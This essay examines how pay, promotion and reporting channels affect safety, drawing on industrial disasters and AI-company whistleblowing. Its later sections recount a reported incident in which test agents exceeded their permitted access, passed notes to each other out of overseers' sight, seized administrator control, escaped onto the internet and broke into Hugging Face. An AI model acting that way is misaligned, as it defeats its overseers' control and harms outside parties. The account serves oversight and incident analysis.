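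Some injured workers testified that they received proper treatment late or not at all because of the fraud. Prosecutors said it also made employees more reluctant to report injuries and left hazards in place. Cardin denied knowing that the bonuses depended on how he classified injuries, but investigators found emails and papers about the link, some of them in his desk. The bonuses went to his employer, which shows that a customer's bonuses can corrupt a supplier's records, just as a firm's bonuses can corrupt the records its employees keep. A hospital that pays an AI vendor extra for reporting few errors would take the same risk.

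One prosecution can't show how common such fraud is. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, worries more about employees who don't report injuries, such as one who hides a sprained wrist because her team would lose its prize. In 2012 it issued a memo discouraging bonuses for low injury counts, and some employers objected. SHRM's *OSHA Policy on Safety Incentives Makes Waves*, an article from a professional body for personnel managers, reports that OSHA asked the objectors for statistics or studies showing that such bonuses make workplaces safer. According to the agency, none of them supplied any. The lack of evidence is striking for a practice that so many employers defended, but it doesn't prove that the bonuses fail, since few employers run studies.

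### The bonus plan at Texas City

Paying staff for the wrong kind of safety can be dangerous even when everyone reports honestly. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) examined what BP's pay had rewarded managers and workers for doing.

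The refinery's bonus plan gave cost control 50% of the weight and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the official rate of recordable injuries, which leaves out deaths. For an employee with a possible bonus of $10,000, $5,000 would have depended on costs and $1,000 on the injury rate. No part of the bonus depended on process safety, such as whether the relief valves worked. BP's individual contracts with its senior managers also covered deaths and vehicle accidents, but health, safety and environmental measures usually made up less than 20% of the total, and none of them covered process safety.

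BP could have measured process safety at the refinery, where a group of five people tracked overdue repairs, equipment inspections and tests of relief valves. No bonus programme used their figures. Managers also closely followed an outside firm's comparisons of refineries, which covered costs, staffing and energy use but had no specific measure of process safety.

A BP task force had already warned about the company's pay. After accidents in 2000 at the Grangemouth complex in Scotland, it concluded that targets in performance contracts had reinforced an excessive focus on short-term cost cutting, and that staff eventually stopped asking questions about safety. At Texas City, a 2002 study found more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years and warned of a possible major accident. Yet the refining division's report to the chief executive for 2004 described real progress on safety and omitted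 three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

The investigators did not show that a better bonus plan would have prevented the explosion. They also blamed budget cuts, broken instruments, poor training and exhausted operators. The plan partly reflected the priorities of the executives in London, who approved its payments and also wanted lower costs. Still, managers who had to choose between repairing an old unit and meeting a cost target knew that meeting the target would increase their bonus.

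### Transocean's "best year"

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still told shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance" in its history. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked for a fuller explanation, Transocean (2011) sent it a letter describing how the company calculated executives' bonuses.

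Safety determined 25% of the annual bonus. Half of that depended on the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. The company's target was 0.73 and its result was 0.74, which earned 95.2% of the target payment.

The other half depended on a score for how serious each incident could have been. A potentially fatal incident scored 30 points, only twice as many as one that could keep somebody off work for more than six months, and the scale went no higher, even for an incident that could destroy a rig. Lower scores were better, and Transocean's 35.4 against a target of 38.0 earned 134.8% for this half. The formula awarded executives 115% of their target for safety in the year of the disaster.

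On the chief executive's recommendation, the directors on the pay committee then used their discretion to pay nothing for the injury rate, which cut the safety payment to 67.4% of target. This reduced the chief executive's bonus by about $107,000. His target bonus was $900,000, and his stock award that year had a target value of $5.4 million. After press reports about the bonuses, the company's senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, according to Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

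The committee had been much stricter a year earlier, when it cancelled the executives' entire bonus for 2009 after deaths in four regions within a short time. In 2008 it had cancelled only the safety part. Executives therefore lost less for the worst accident in the company's recent history than for the deaths of the previous year. The committee may have had good reasons, since it noted how much work executives had done after the blowout, but an executive couldn't have predicted any of these decisions from the written plan. Directors need discretion when a formula gives an absurd result, but it is a weak incentive if nobody knows beforehand how they will use it.

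### Evidence from larger groups of companies

Unlike these two cases, studies of larger groups of companies don't depend on a disaster having happened, but they mostly measure injuries to workers rather than explosions or harm to the public.

*Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017) summarises research by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel on American companies. Investors punish companies that miss analysts' profit forecasts, so a company that meets or barely beats a forecast is more likely to have cut costs to get there. Caskey and Ozel combined federal injury records with companies' accounts and found that injury rates were roughly 12% higher at companies that met or just beat forecasts than at other companies.

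The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and with discretionary spending patterns that suggested cuts to training and supervision. The study can't rule out every other explanation, because the researchers did not choose which companies came under pressure. A rush of orders, for example, might both raise profits and tire workers out. But the link was weaker in industries with strong unions, at companies with many government contracts, and in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation. One would expect this if managers were trading safety for profit, because each of these conditions makes that harder or more expensive.

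The result on compensation costs is the most worrying for AI. Managers seem to protect people better when the firm has to pay for their injuries, and AI companies pay for little of the harm their models may do to third parties. Anthropic, now a listed company, also has profit forecasts to meet.

Tying employees' pay to the share price doesn't always harm safety. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* found that injury rates fell when companies gave ordinary employees options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. To isolate the effect of the options, the researchers used a mid-2000s change in accounting rules as a natural experiment, along with a second statistical method. The change made companies count options as an expense, which gave them a reason to grant fewer.

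The reduction was larger where workers could easily change employers and where they could more easily leave the work to their colleagues. This fits the researchers' explanation that stock options persuade experienced people to stay and to cooperate. They also checked whether employees with options had become less willing to report safety problems, and found that this did not explain the result. The summary of the study gives no effect size, so the result is hard to compare with the 12% that Caskey and Ozel found.

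Neither study directly tests the effect of safety terms in executives' contracts. The study of independent boards comes closer, but it can't isolate the effect of these terms from that of the new boards' other changes. The evidence therefore doesn't support promising directors that a safety target in the chief executive's bonus will reduce harm by any particular amount.

### Microsoft's security bonus

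Microsoft has tied its senior leaders' pay to goals for one kind of safety, protection against hackers. It did so in 2024, after a US government review board called its security culture inadequate, as Tom Warren reported in The Verge. A few months earlier, it had launched its Secure Future Initiative, a large programme of security work.

Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) describes how the company set executives' cash bonuses for the year to June 2025. Revenue and operating profit determined 70% of the chief executive's bonus. Directors decided the other 30% by judging his performance in three areas: security; products, customers and stakeholders; and culture. For other top executives the split was 50–50, so security could affect a larger share of their bonuses. Examples of the security criteria include finding and reducing risks, fixing problems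 faster through automation, and encouraging staff to think about security. None of the examples in the three areas mentions the safety of AI models by name.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, received 117% of target for the financial part of his cash bonus and 151.67% for the part that includes security, according to *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, a report on the German site finanzen.net. The bonus came to $9.5 million. His total pay was about $96.5 million, of which $84.2 million was stock.

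Security could therefore directly affect only a small part of his pay. His target bonus was $7.5 million, and the three areas that directors judged earned him about $3.4 million, or 3.5% of his total pay. A stock award 10% smaller would have cost him $8.4 million. The size of that award depended on revenue growth in cloud services, consumer products and games, adjusted for how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. A major break-in could also reduce revenue and the share price, so he had more reason to care about security than the bonus alone suggests. He had less financial reason to care about weaknesses that customers and investors would never notice.

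The following year's pay fits the same pattern. Nadella received $90.6 million, including a larger cash bonus of $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the fall in his total pay to lower revenue from Xbox, the games business, while every other division met or exceeded its targets.

It is hard to say whether the bonus made Microsoft more secure. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the company devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its most important security work. According to Yahoo Finance's *Microsoft strengthens in-house cyber governance, training*, an earlier progress report said the company was close to completing five of the 28 objectives in its plan. Both figures measure work rather than break-ins prevented. Microsoft was also under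 pressure from the government and its customers, and might have assigned the same engineers without changing anyone's bonus. Linking pay to security probably helped keep it on executives' agendas after the criticism faded, but there is no similar company without such a link to compare Microsoft with.

### Shares and promotion

Many employees of AI companies hold shares or options worth far more than their annual bonus. Shares have an advantage over a launch bonus, because someone who owns 0.01% of a company bears 0.01% of both what a delay costs it and what it pays for any harm. The 0.01% cancels out in the earlier formula for stopping a launch, so she would want to stop in the same cases as the company's other owners. But she has no financial reason to count harm that the company doesn't pay for. If she plans to sell next month, she may also give less weight than the other owners to what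 happens after that.

Stock options can make risk more attractive. Suppose an employee has an option to buy shares at today's price of $100. If the company delays a launch, the price stays at $100 and her option earns nothing. If it launches, the price is equally likely to rise to $150 or fall to $50. Shareholders gain nothing on average, but she makes $50 per share in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one. Research on ordinary employees' options suggests that better cooperation can outweigh this temptation in factories and warehouses, where one worker can't do much to move the share price. That is less reassuring when a handful of executives are deciding whether to release a model, because their decision can move the price.

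Owning shares can also lead employees to oppose board decisions that threaten the shares' value, as happened when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. A company could reduce this pressure by paying safety staff more in salary and less in shares, though they might then feel less committed to the company.

Promotion can be a stronger incentive than bonuses or shares, though firms seldom list it as one. Suppose launching a product gets an engineer promoted, with a raise of $40,000 a year. Over five years that is worth $200,000, so a $10,000 safety bonus will do little to change her priorities. A launch is also easy to describe to a promotion committee. An engineer who spent six months finding a fault that would not have caused harm until the following year has much less to show, and if she persuaded the company to cancel the product, she may have nothing to show. The responsible-AI practitioners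 whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed had this difficulty when they sought credit in performance reviews.

Firms can correct some of this with little effort. A promotion committee can treat a well-argued decision to delay as an achievement, and check how a product performed in its first six months before giving anyone credit for launching it. It can also ask the product's safety reviewers whether the candidate answered their objections. Yahoo Finance reports that Microsoft now considers in performance reviews whether employees have adopted its security standards. This reaches many more people than an executive bonus does, but managers can easily treat it as a formality.

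### Leading indicators

Reducing the reward for speed is the simplest change, but it won't suit every firm, because some need to compete on speed and lose good managers if they pay less. A firm that wants to reward safety directly has to choose a measure. Counts of injuries or incidents are lagging indicators, which record harm after it has happened. They suit frequent, minor harm, but if a disaster might happen once in 30 years, a team can score perfectly for 29 years while its safeguards decay.

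Leading indicators measure the condition of the safeguards, such as the share of relief valves that workers tested on time. SHRM's *Viewpoint* recommends using them in bonus plans, along with rewards for reporting near misses and anonymous surveys that ask staff whether a bonus deters them from reporting. Its author suspects that employees would report an injury if their department would lose a pizza party, but might hesitate if they would lose their annual bonus. After Texas City, BP began to give its senior executives regular reports on both leading and lagging indicators of process safety, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that the executives were using them. Reporting an indicator to executives is a weaker step than tying pay to it, but it is a sensible way to find out whether the indicator is meaningful.

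A leading indicator can still measure the wrong danger. In 2004, observers at Texas City recorded 48,000 checks on how workers behaved, a total that would have looked good in a bonus plan. But the programme did not normally examine equipment, management decisions or process safety. Managers measured behaviour because they attributed 90% of the refinery's injuries to unsafe acts, as they had told staff in 2001.

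For the bank's chatbot, useful indicators might be the share of customers' actual topics that the tests cover, the share of reviewers' objections that received an answer before launch, and the time between an alert and a shutdown in an unannounced drill. A firm could also have an outsider plant known faults in a system before testing. If the outsider plants 20 faults and the testers find 14, the tests caught 70%. The testers can't improve that figure by not reporting faults. They might learn what kinds of faults to expect, so the firm would have to vary them.

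### A safety condition on the whole bonus

Most bonus plans add their parts together. If safety has a 10% weight, a manager who fails completely on safety can still collect 90% of her bonus. A firm can instead pay no bonus at all unless she meets a minimum safety standard, so that she can't earn more by skipping required safety work to move faster.

This is a strong incentive, but it can go wrong. If bonuses depend on nobody getting hurt or no incident occurring, one report can cancel a whole team's bonuses, so the temptation to hide it is much greater than under a 10% weight. And once an accident in February has cancelled the bonus, the condition gives nobody a reason to be careful for the rest of the year. Both problems are smaller when the condition concerns conduct that staff control and someone else can check. The bank could have required the product manager to finish the agreed tests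 and answer every written objection before launch. If it had, leaving the risk officer's note unanswered would have held up a bonus, and somebody would almost certainly have replied.

The condition must also be modest enough that directors will enforce it. A committee that would have to cancel 50 people's bonuses over a trivial lapse will look for an excuse not to, and staff will then expect it to do the same next time.

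### Deferral and clawback

Annual bonuses reward a launch long before its results are known. A firm can defer part of the bonus for some years and cancel it if serious problems emerge, or pay the bonus and recover it later (clawback). Deferral is easier to enforce because the firm doesn't have to sue for money the employee has already spent.

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious fault. A month of testing would find and fix it, but the delay would cost her $20,000 of this year's bonus. The firm is holding $100,000 of her pay for one year and will keep it if a fault comes to light in that time. If the model has a fault, there is a 30% chance of that happening. Launching now costs her an expected $3,000 (0.10 × 0.30 × $100,000), so she launches. If the firm were holding $400,000 for three years, and a fault had an 80% chance of emerging in that time,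 launching would cost her an expected $32,000, and she would wait.

The money at risk has to include pay from earlier years. If the firm can cancel only the bonus for this launch, a manager who launches will at worst get no bonus, the same as if she hadn't launched. New England bank presidents took fewer risks when their own wealth was exposed, which is some evidence that larger personal stakes change behaviour, although they stood to lose their savings rather than a future payment.

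American clawback rules are narrower. The cover of Microsoft's (2026) annual report has a box for companies to tick if they have made accounting corrections that require them to consider recovering executives' bonuses. The rule behind that box covers accounting errors, so it does not apply to an executive whose unsafe product earned real profits. A board that wants to recover pay after a safety failure has to write that right into its own contracts and define the failure precisely enough to persuade a court.

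Deferring an executive's pay has drawbacks. People value money less when they have to wait for it, so the firm must promise more, and a rival that wants to hire the executive may offer to replace what she would forfeit. She may also lose pay over a fault that no reasonable person could have found. Judging executives by whether they took reasonable steps, as Britain does with senior managers, is fairer than judging them by whether harm occurred, but someone independent has to make that judgment.

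Deferring more of an executive's pay for longer gives her more reason to hope that nobody discovers a fault. If she has $400,000 at stake and learns of a problem in the second year of the deferral, she might discourage her staff from investigating it. The firm can reduce this risk by cancelling all the deferred pay of anyone who conceals a fault, but little or none of it for anyone who promptly reports their own mistake. The executive should also have no say over whether her staff's reports reach the people who decide her pay.

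## How warnings travel upward and who acts on them

An employee who finds a fault that could cost her boss his deferred pay needs a way to report it without going through him. The hypothetical bank had only a form, and the risk officer's reservation about loan advice was recorded there but went no further. Before her warning could protect a customer, somebody had to notice the problem and report it. Somebody then had to judge how serious it was and pass it to a person with power over the chatbot, who had to act.

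People often fail to notice a problem because it looks normal, as foam strikes did to space shuttle managers. Those who notice may not report it because they don't know whom to tell, expect no answer, or fear for their jobs. A bonus for low incident counts gives them another reason to keep quiet. The person who judges the report may lack the expertise or be the manager whose launch it would delay.

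A warning can also weaken on the way up. A call-centre worker reports that the chatbot told a customer she could safely skip loan payments. Her supervisor writes that some answers about loans need correcting, and the weekly summary for the head of retail banking mentions minor content issues. Nobody has lied, but the summary gives the head of retail banking no reason to act. Even with the full story, she may decide that the launch matters more.

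If each of the five steps works 80% of the time and they fail independently, 33% of warnings lead to action (0.8⁵). If the bank sets up a hotline that makes reporting work perfectly and changes nothing else, the share rises to 41%. Raising all five steps to 90% would bring it to 59%.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

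The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts may phone for details. They then remove the names and send back a dated slip as proof of the report. They alert the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards and put the anonymous reports in a public database.

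The slip is valuable to the person who reported. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule unintentionally, it will normally waive the penalty, provided she reported within ten days and has no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

European law calls this approach a just culture. Under a 2014 regulation, an airline may not punish staff for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not protected. A common test is whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person will mostly teach the others to hide their mistakes.

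An AI company could apply this rule without much change. An engineer who accidentally gives a test access to the internet and reports it the same day should keep her job and her bonus, but one who knowingly switches off the monitoring to meet a deadline should not. A shortcut that the whole team takes is a harder case. The company should probably treat it as a management problem, because disciplining whoever happened to be caught would leave the shortcut in place.

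Anonymity is harder to protect in an AI company than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, while the subject of a report about an unreleased model may be enough to identify its author. Airlines also lose little by sharing a near miss, but an AI company that shares one may reveal how it trains its models. Aviation became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so the accident record can't show how much the reports contributed. The number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is either, because reporting is voluntary.

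### Why more reports can be a good sign

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher in organisational behaviour, studied eight hospital units and found that the better-led ones had higher recorded rates of drug errors, the opposite of what she expected. Staff in those units seemed more willing to talk about mistakes, so more of their errors were recorded. Eight units are too few to prove a general rule, but the finding shows how a manager who rewards the unit with the fewest recorded errors might be rewarding the one that hides the most errors.

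Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested a similar idea on a much larger scale in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They analysed more than a million reports made by employees of roughly a thousand listed American companies through systems run by NAVEX, the largest supplier of internal hotlines. A company whose volume of reports was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Companies with more reports also tended to pay lower government fines.

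This is probably because managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it reaches a court or regulator. But companies that encourage reports probably also have more careful managers, who would face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. The study therefore doesn't show that installing a hotline cuts settlements by a fifth. Most of the reports also concerned ordinary corporate trouble, such as harassment or accounting, rather than rare disasters. The result is still strong enough that a board should be suspicious when it receives no reports. If the bank's directors see none about the chatbot for a year, they should ask whether staff know how to make a report and how the last person who made one was treated.

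### Anthropic's process for reporting breaches

Anthropic has a separate process for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who is unsure whether something breaks the policy can first ask informally. If she makes a formal report, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach and document the findings.

An Anthropic employee who reports a concern can give her name or stay anonymous. Anthropic uses NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies. She can also choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work for him, so she can avoid the officer if he made the decision she is complaining about. A director must also receive any report about the officer, but no such rule covers reports about the chief executive.

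Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the investigator rejected. This is sensible because several rejected reports about the same team may reveal a problem that no single report proved. If an investigator confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

Employees can only report what they know about. Anthropic therefore gives at least 200 of them the complete version of each Risk Report, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received the complete version. They now get one with a few redactions, which protects secrets but means fewer people can spot an omission.

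The biggest gap in Anthropic's reporting process is its scope. AIWI points out that it covers breaches of the scaling policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published when AIWI reviewed this one. An engineer who discovers a danger that doesn't breach the scaling policy would have to report it another way.

### OpenAI's two procedures

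OpenAI's procedures cover more subjects but handle safety warnings less formally than reports of misconduct. OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. The following month, journalists revealed that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement, and according to AIWI it published its whistleblowing policy after the reports. Anthropic now promises that no such agreement will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement exists.

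OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days. An investigator without a conflict of interest collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, the company checks about a month after closing the case whether that person has suffered retaliation.

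When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and has no deadline.

The difference is reasonable because two competent researchers can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate without either having done anything wrong, and an investigator would be a poor judge of the science. But the procedure mainly checks who made the decision, so an informed executive could make a bad decision and still pass. The categories also overlap. An intentional breach of safety policy counts as misconduct, while failure to follow the Preparedness Framework is listed as a safety concern. An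 employee who reports such a failure may not know whether it was intentional, yet that determines whether she gets an investigation.

Published whistleblowing policies at least let employees compare firms' promises before they need to rely on them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) credited OpenAI with a public policy covering how it investigates reports and protects the people who make them. At that time, Anthropic had published only an outline of its reporting channels, though it had given further details in a survey.

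### Legal protection in California and Europe

A company's promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce. AIWI notes that internal policies rarely give American employees enforceable rights, because most employment contracts let the company dismiss people at will. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that people who had reported internally brought more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Using the official channel therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though the finding doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, since most people may try their employer first.

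California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose jobs at frontier AI developers include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to someone in the company with power to investigate, and they can enforce this right in court. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

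The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused. For OpenAI, the monthly updates are a stricter requirement than its own promise to tell the employee when a safety review has ended.

The law's weakness is its high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks the company is monitoring its tests badly may be unable to link this to harm on that scale. An engineer who finds a danger outside her own job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

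The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. If an employer treats a worker badly after a report, it must prove that its reasons had nothing to do with the report. Workers who go to the press are protected only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

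The directive covers breaches of particular EU laws rather than danger in general, and since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. A worker who reports that her company skipped a required risk assessment is therefore in a stronger position than one who reports that a lawful assessment reached the wrong answer.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during tests of their hacking ability. Staff and monitoring software had detected signs of trouble several times since May. OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August.

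In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw a model working as an agent use an improvised message board where agents passed notes to one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to, but no pause followed. OpenAI's account of that month doesn't identify the team or mention anyone the team told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of the company's research network. The staff who responded traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the message board and a shared software service to move through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before.

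The agents kept using the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and other evidence that the agents had taken control. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and spent that day and the next closing the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

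By the next day agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had got in. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stop the tests and investigate. The next day, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared what they knew, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that this was a week after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its part quickly once it knew, but Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI learned of it.

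The shutdown took several attempts. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use.

People and software detected trouble in May, June and early July, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. The on-call staff in June judged that the test could continue. The leaders in July either did not hear what those staff knew about the message board or heard it without learning why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault in one piece of software, repaired that software, and restarted the tests with agents that had already learned to look for ways out.

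The timing of the alerts may have made it harder to respond. By the dates in OpenAI's account, those of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, and the outage began on a national holiday. OpenAI doesn't blame staffing, but a small weekend team is less likely to include somebody who remembers what another team saw in May.

Almost all of this account comes from OpenAI. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident independently, but Forlini reports that their review covered only 7 to 13 July. They studied how the agents behaved during the attack, not why staff let the tests continue in June. State inquiries may eventually show who knew what. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

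### The two employees' emails

In late September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned senior executives months before the break-in. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, describe emails in which the two expressed concern that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the version in DT Next, the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

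If this account is accurate, the warning got through four of the five steps. Two people noticed a weakness, reported it in writing, judged it serious and reached executives who could have acted. An anonymous hotline would not have helped, because the executives already knew about the weakness and put the schedule first. Only someone with authority over them, or a rule they could not waive, would have helped.

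OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety and took all security reports seriously. He said it had internal channels for safety issues, had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He did not dispute the emails in the published reply. The newspaper, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, saw the emails, but readers have only its summary and can't tell how specific the warnings were.

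Outsiders also had trouble being heard. Patrick Wardle, of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, told the reporters that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports. It reached the right engineers after he contacted friends at the company and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who all responded. A researcher without friends there might have given up.

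### What hindsight hides

In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a historical episode had ended and left others to guess. Those who knew the ending thought it had been much more predictable than the others did. Anyone who reads about the June alert after the break-in also knows the outcome, which the on-call staff did not. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response.

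OpenAI's June decision could be careless or reasonable, depending on how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Nobody outside the company knows that number, though OpenAI could publish it. Suppose a break-in costs $50 million, and pausing a test for a day to investigate costs $100,000. If pausing would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile when more than one in 500 alerts leads to a break-in. If OpenAI had 50 such alerts a year and one led to a break-in, it should have paused every time. If it had 5,000, pausing for all of them would cost $500 million to prevent a $50 million loss.

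This defence is much weaker for the decision to restart on 7 July, because by then staff had more than an ambiguous alert. They knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and colleagues had recorded the message board nine days before the outage investigation ended. Few companies can have seen agents take such control often and found it harmless. Waiting a week to work out what the agents had been doing would have delayed some tests, but at least one of the models being tested was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

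DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's managers alone caused its troubles, though missing an attack is a different failure from noticing the early signs and carrying on.

### OpenAI's new rules for incidents

OpenAI has promised four changes to what happens after an alert. It is writing a severity scale that defines which model behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round security controls and unauthorised contact between agents. The May sighting and the June alert would both seem to qualify. With such a scale, the person on call would no longer have to decide alone whether messages between agents are an emergency.

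OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning and actions, detect something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The pause rule is the most important of the four. It requires a test to pause after an alert unless somebody shows that the alert was false. In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. The responders could explain the activity, but it was real, so the new rule would have required a pause.

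Finally, OpenAI says it will define who can pause work, isolate systems, inform outsiders affected by an incident and approve a restart. Naming someone to approve restarts would address the mistake of 7 July, if that person must see the earlier alerts first. This would be especially useful because, by some accounts, OpenAI was reorganising its Preparedness team that month.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company already knew what it was looking for and gave no figure for false alarms. If the monitors page people five times a night, staff will learn to dismiss the alerts quickly. The company can limit this by recording every alert and what it turned out to be, then adjusting the alert scale.

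Some of the promises also depend on tools that OpenAI was still building in August, such as ones to halt a type of test across the company and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. When a model in training reached a public chatbot in September, the alert met the new target, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours, compared with the half hour allowed for a decision. DT Next reports that OpenAI then found other cases of unauthorised internet access that its monitors had missed. At least some warnings that autumn reached people who acted on them, as OpenAI later scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected.

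### Three dismissals in October

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

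The two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

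Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its secrets. Wang said it fired her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, but it never did. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that, by the researchers' account, she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

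A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they have criticised it. Otherwise, making a safety complaint would protect employees from dismissal for any misconduct. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. The two sides dispute whether these disclosures were authorised, and outsiders can't settle this from public statements.

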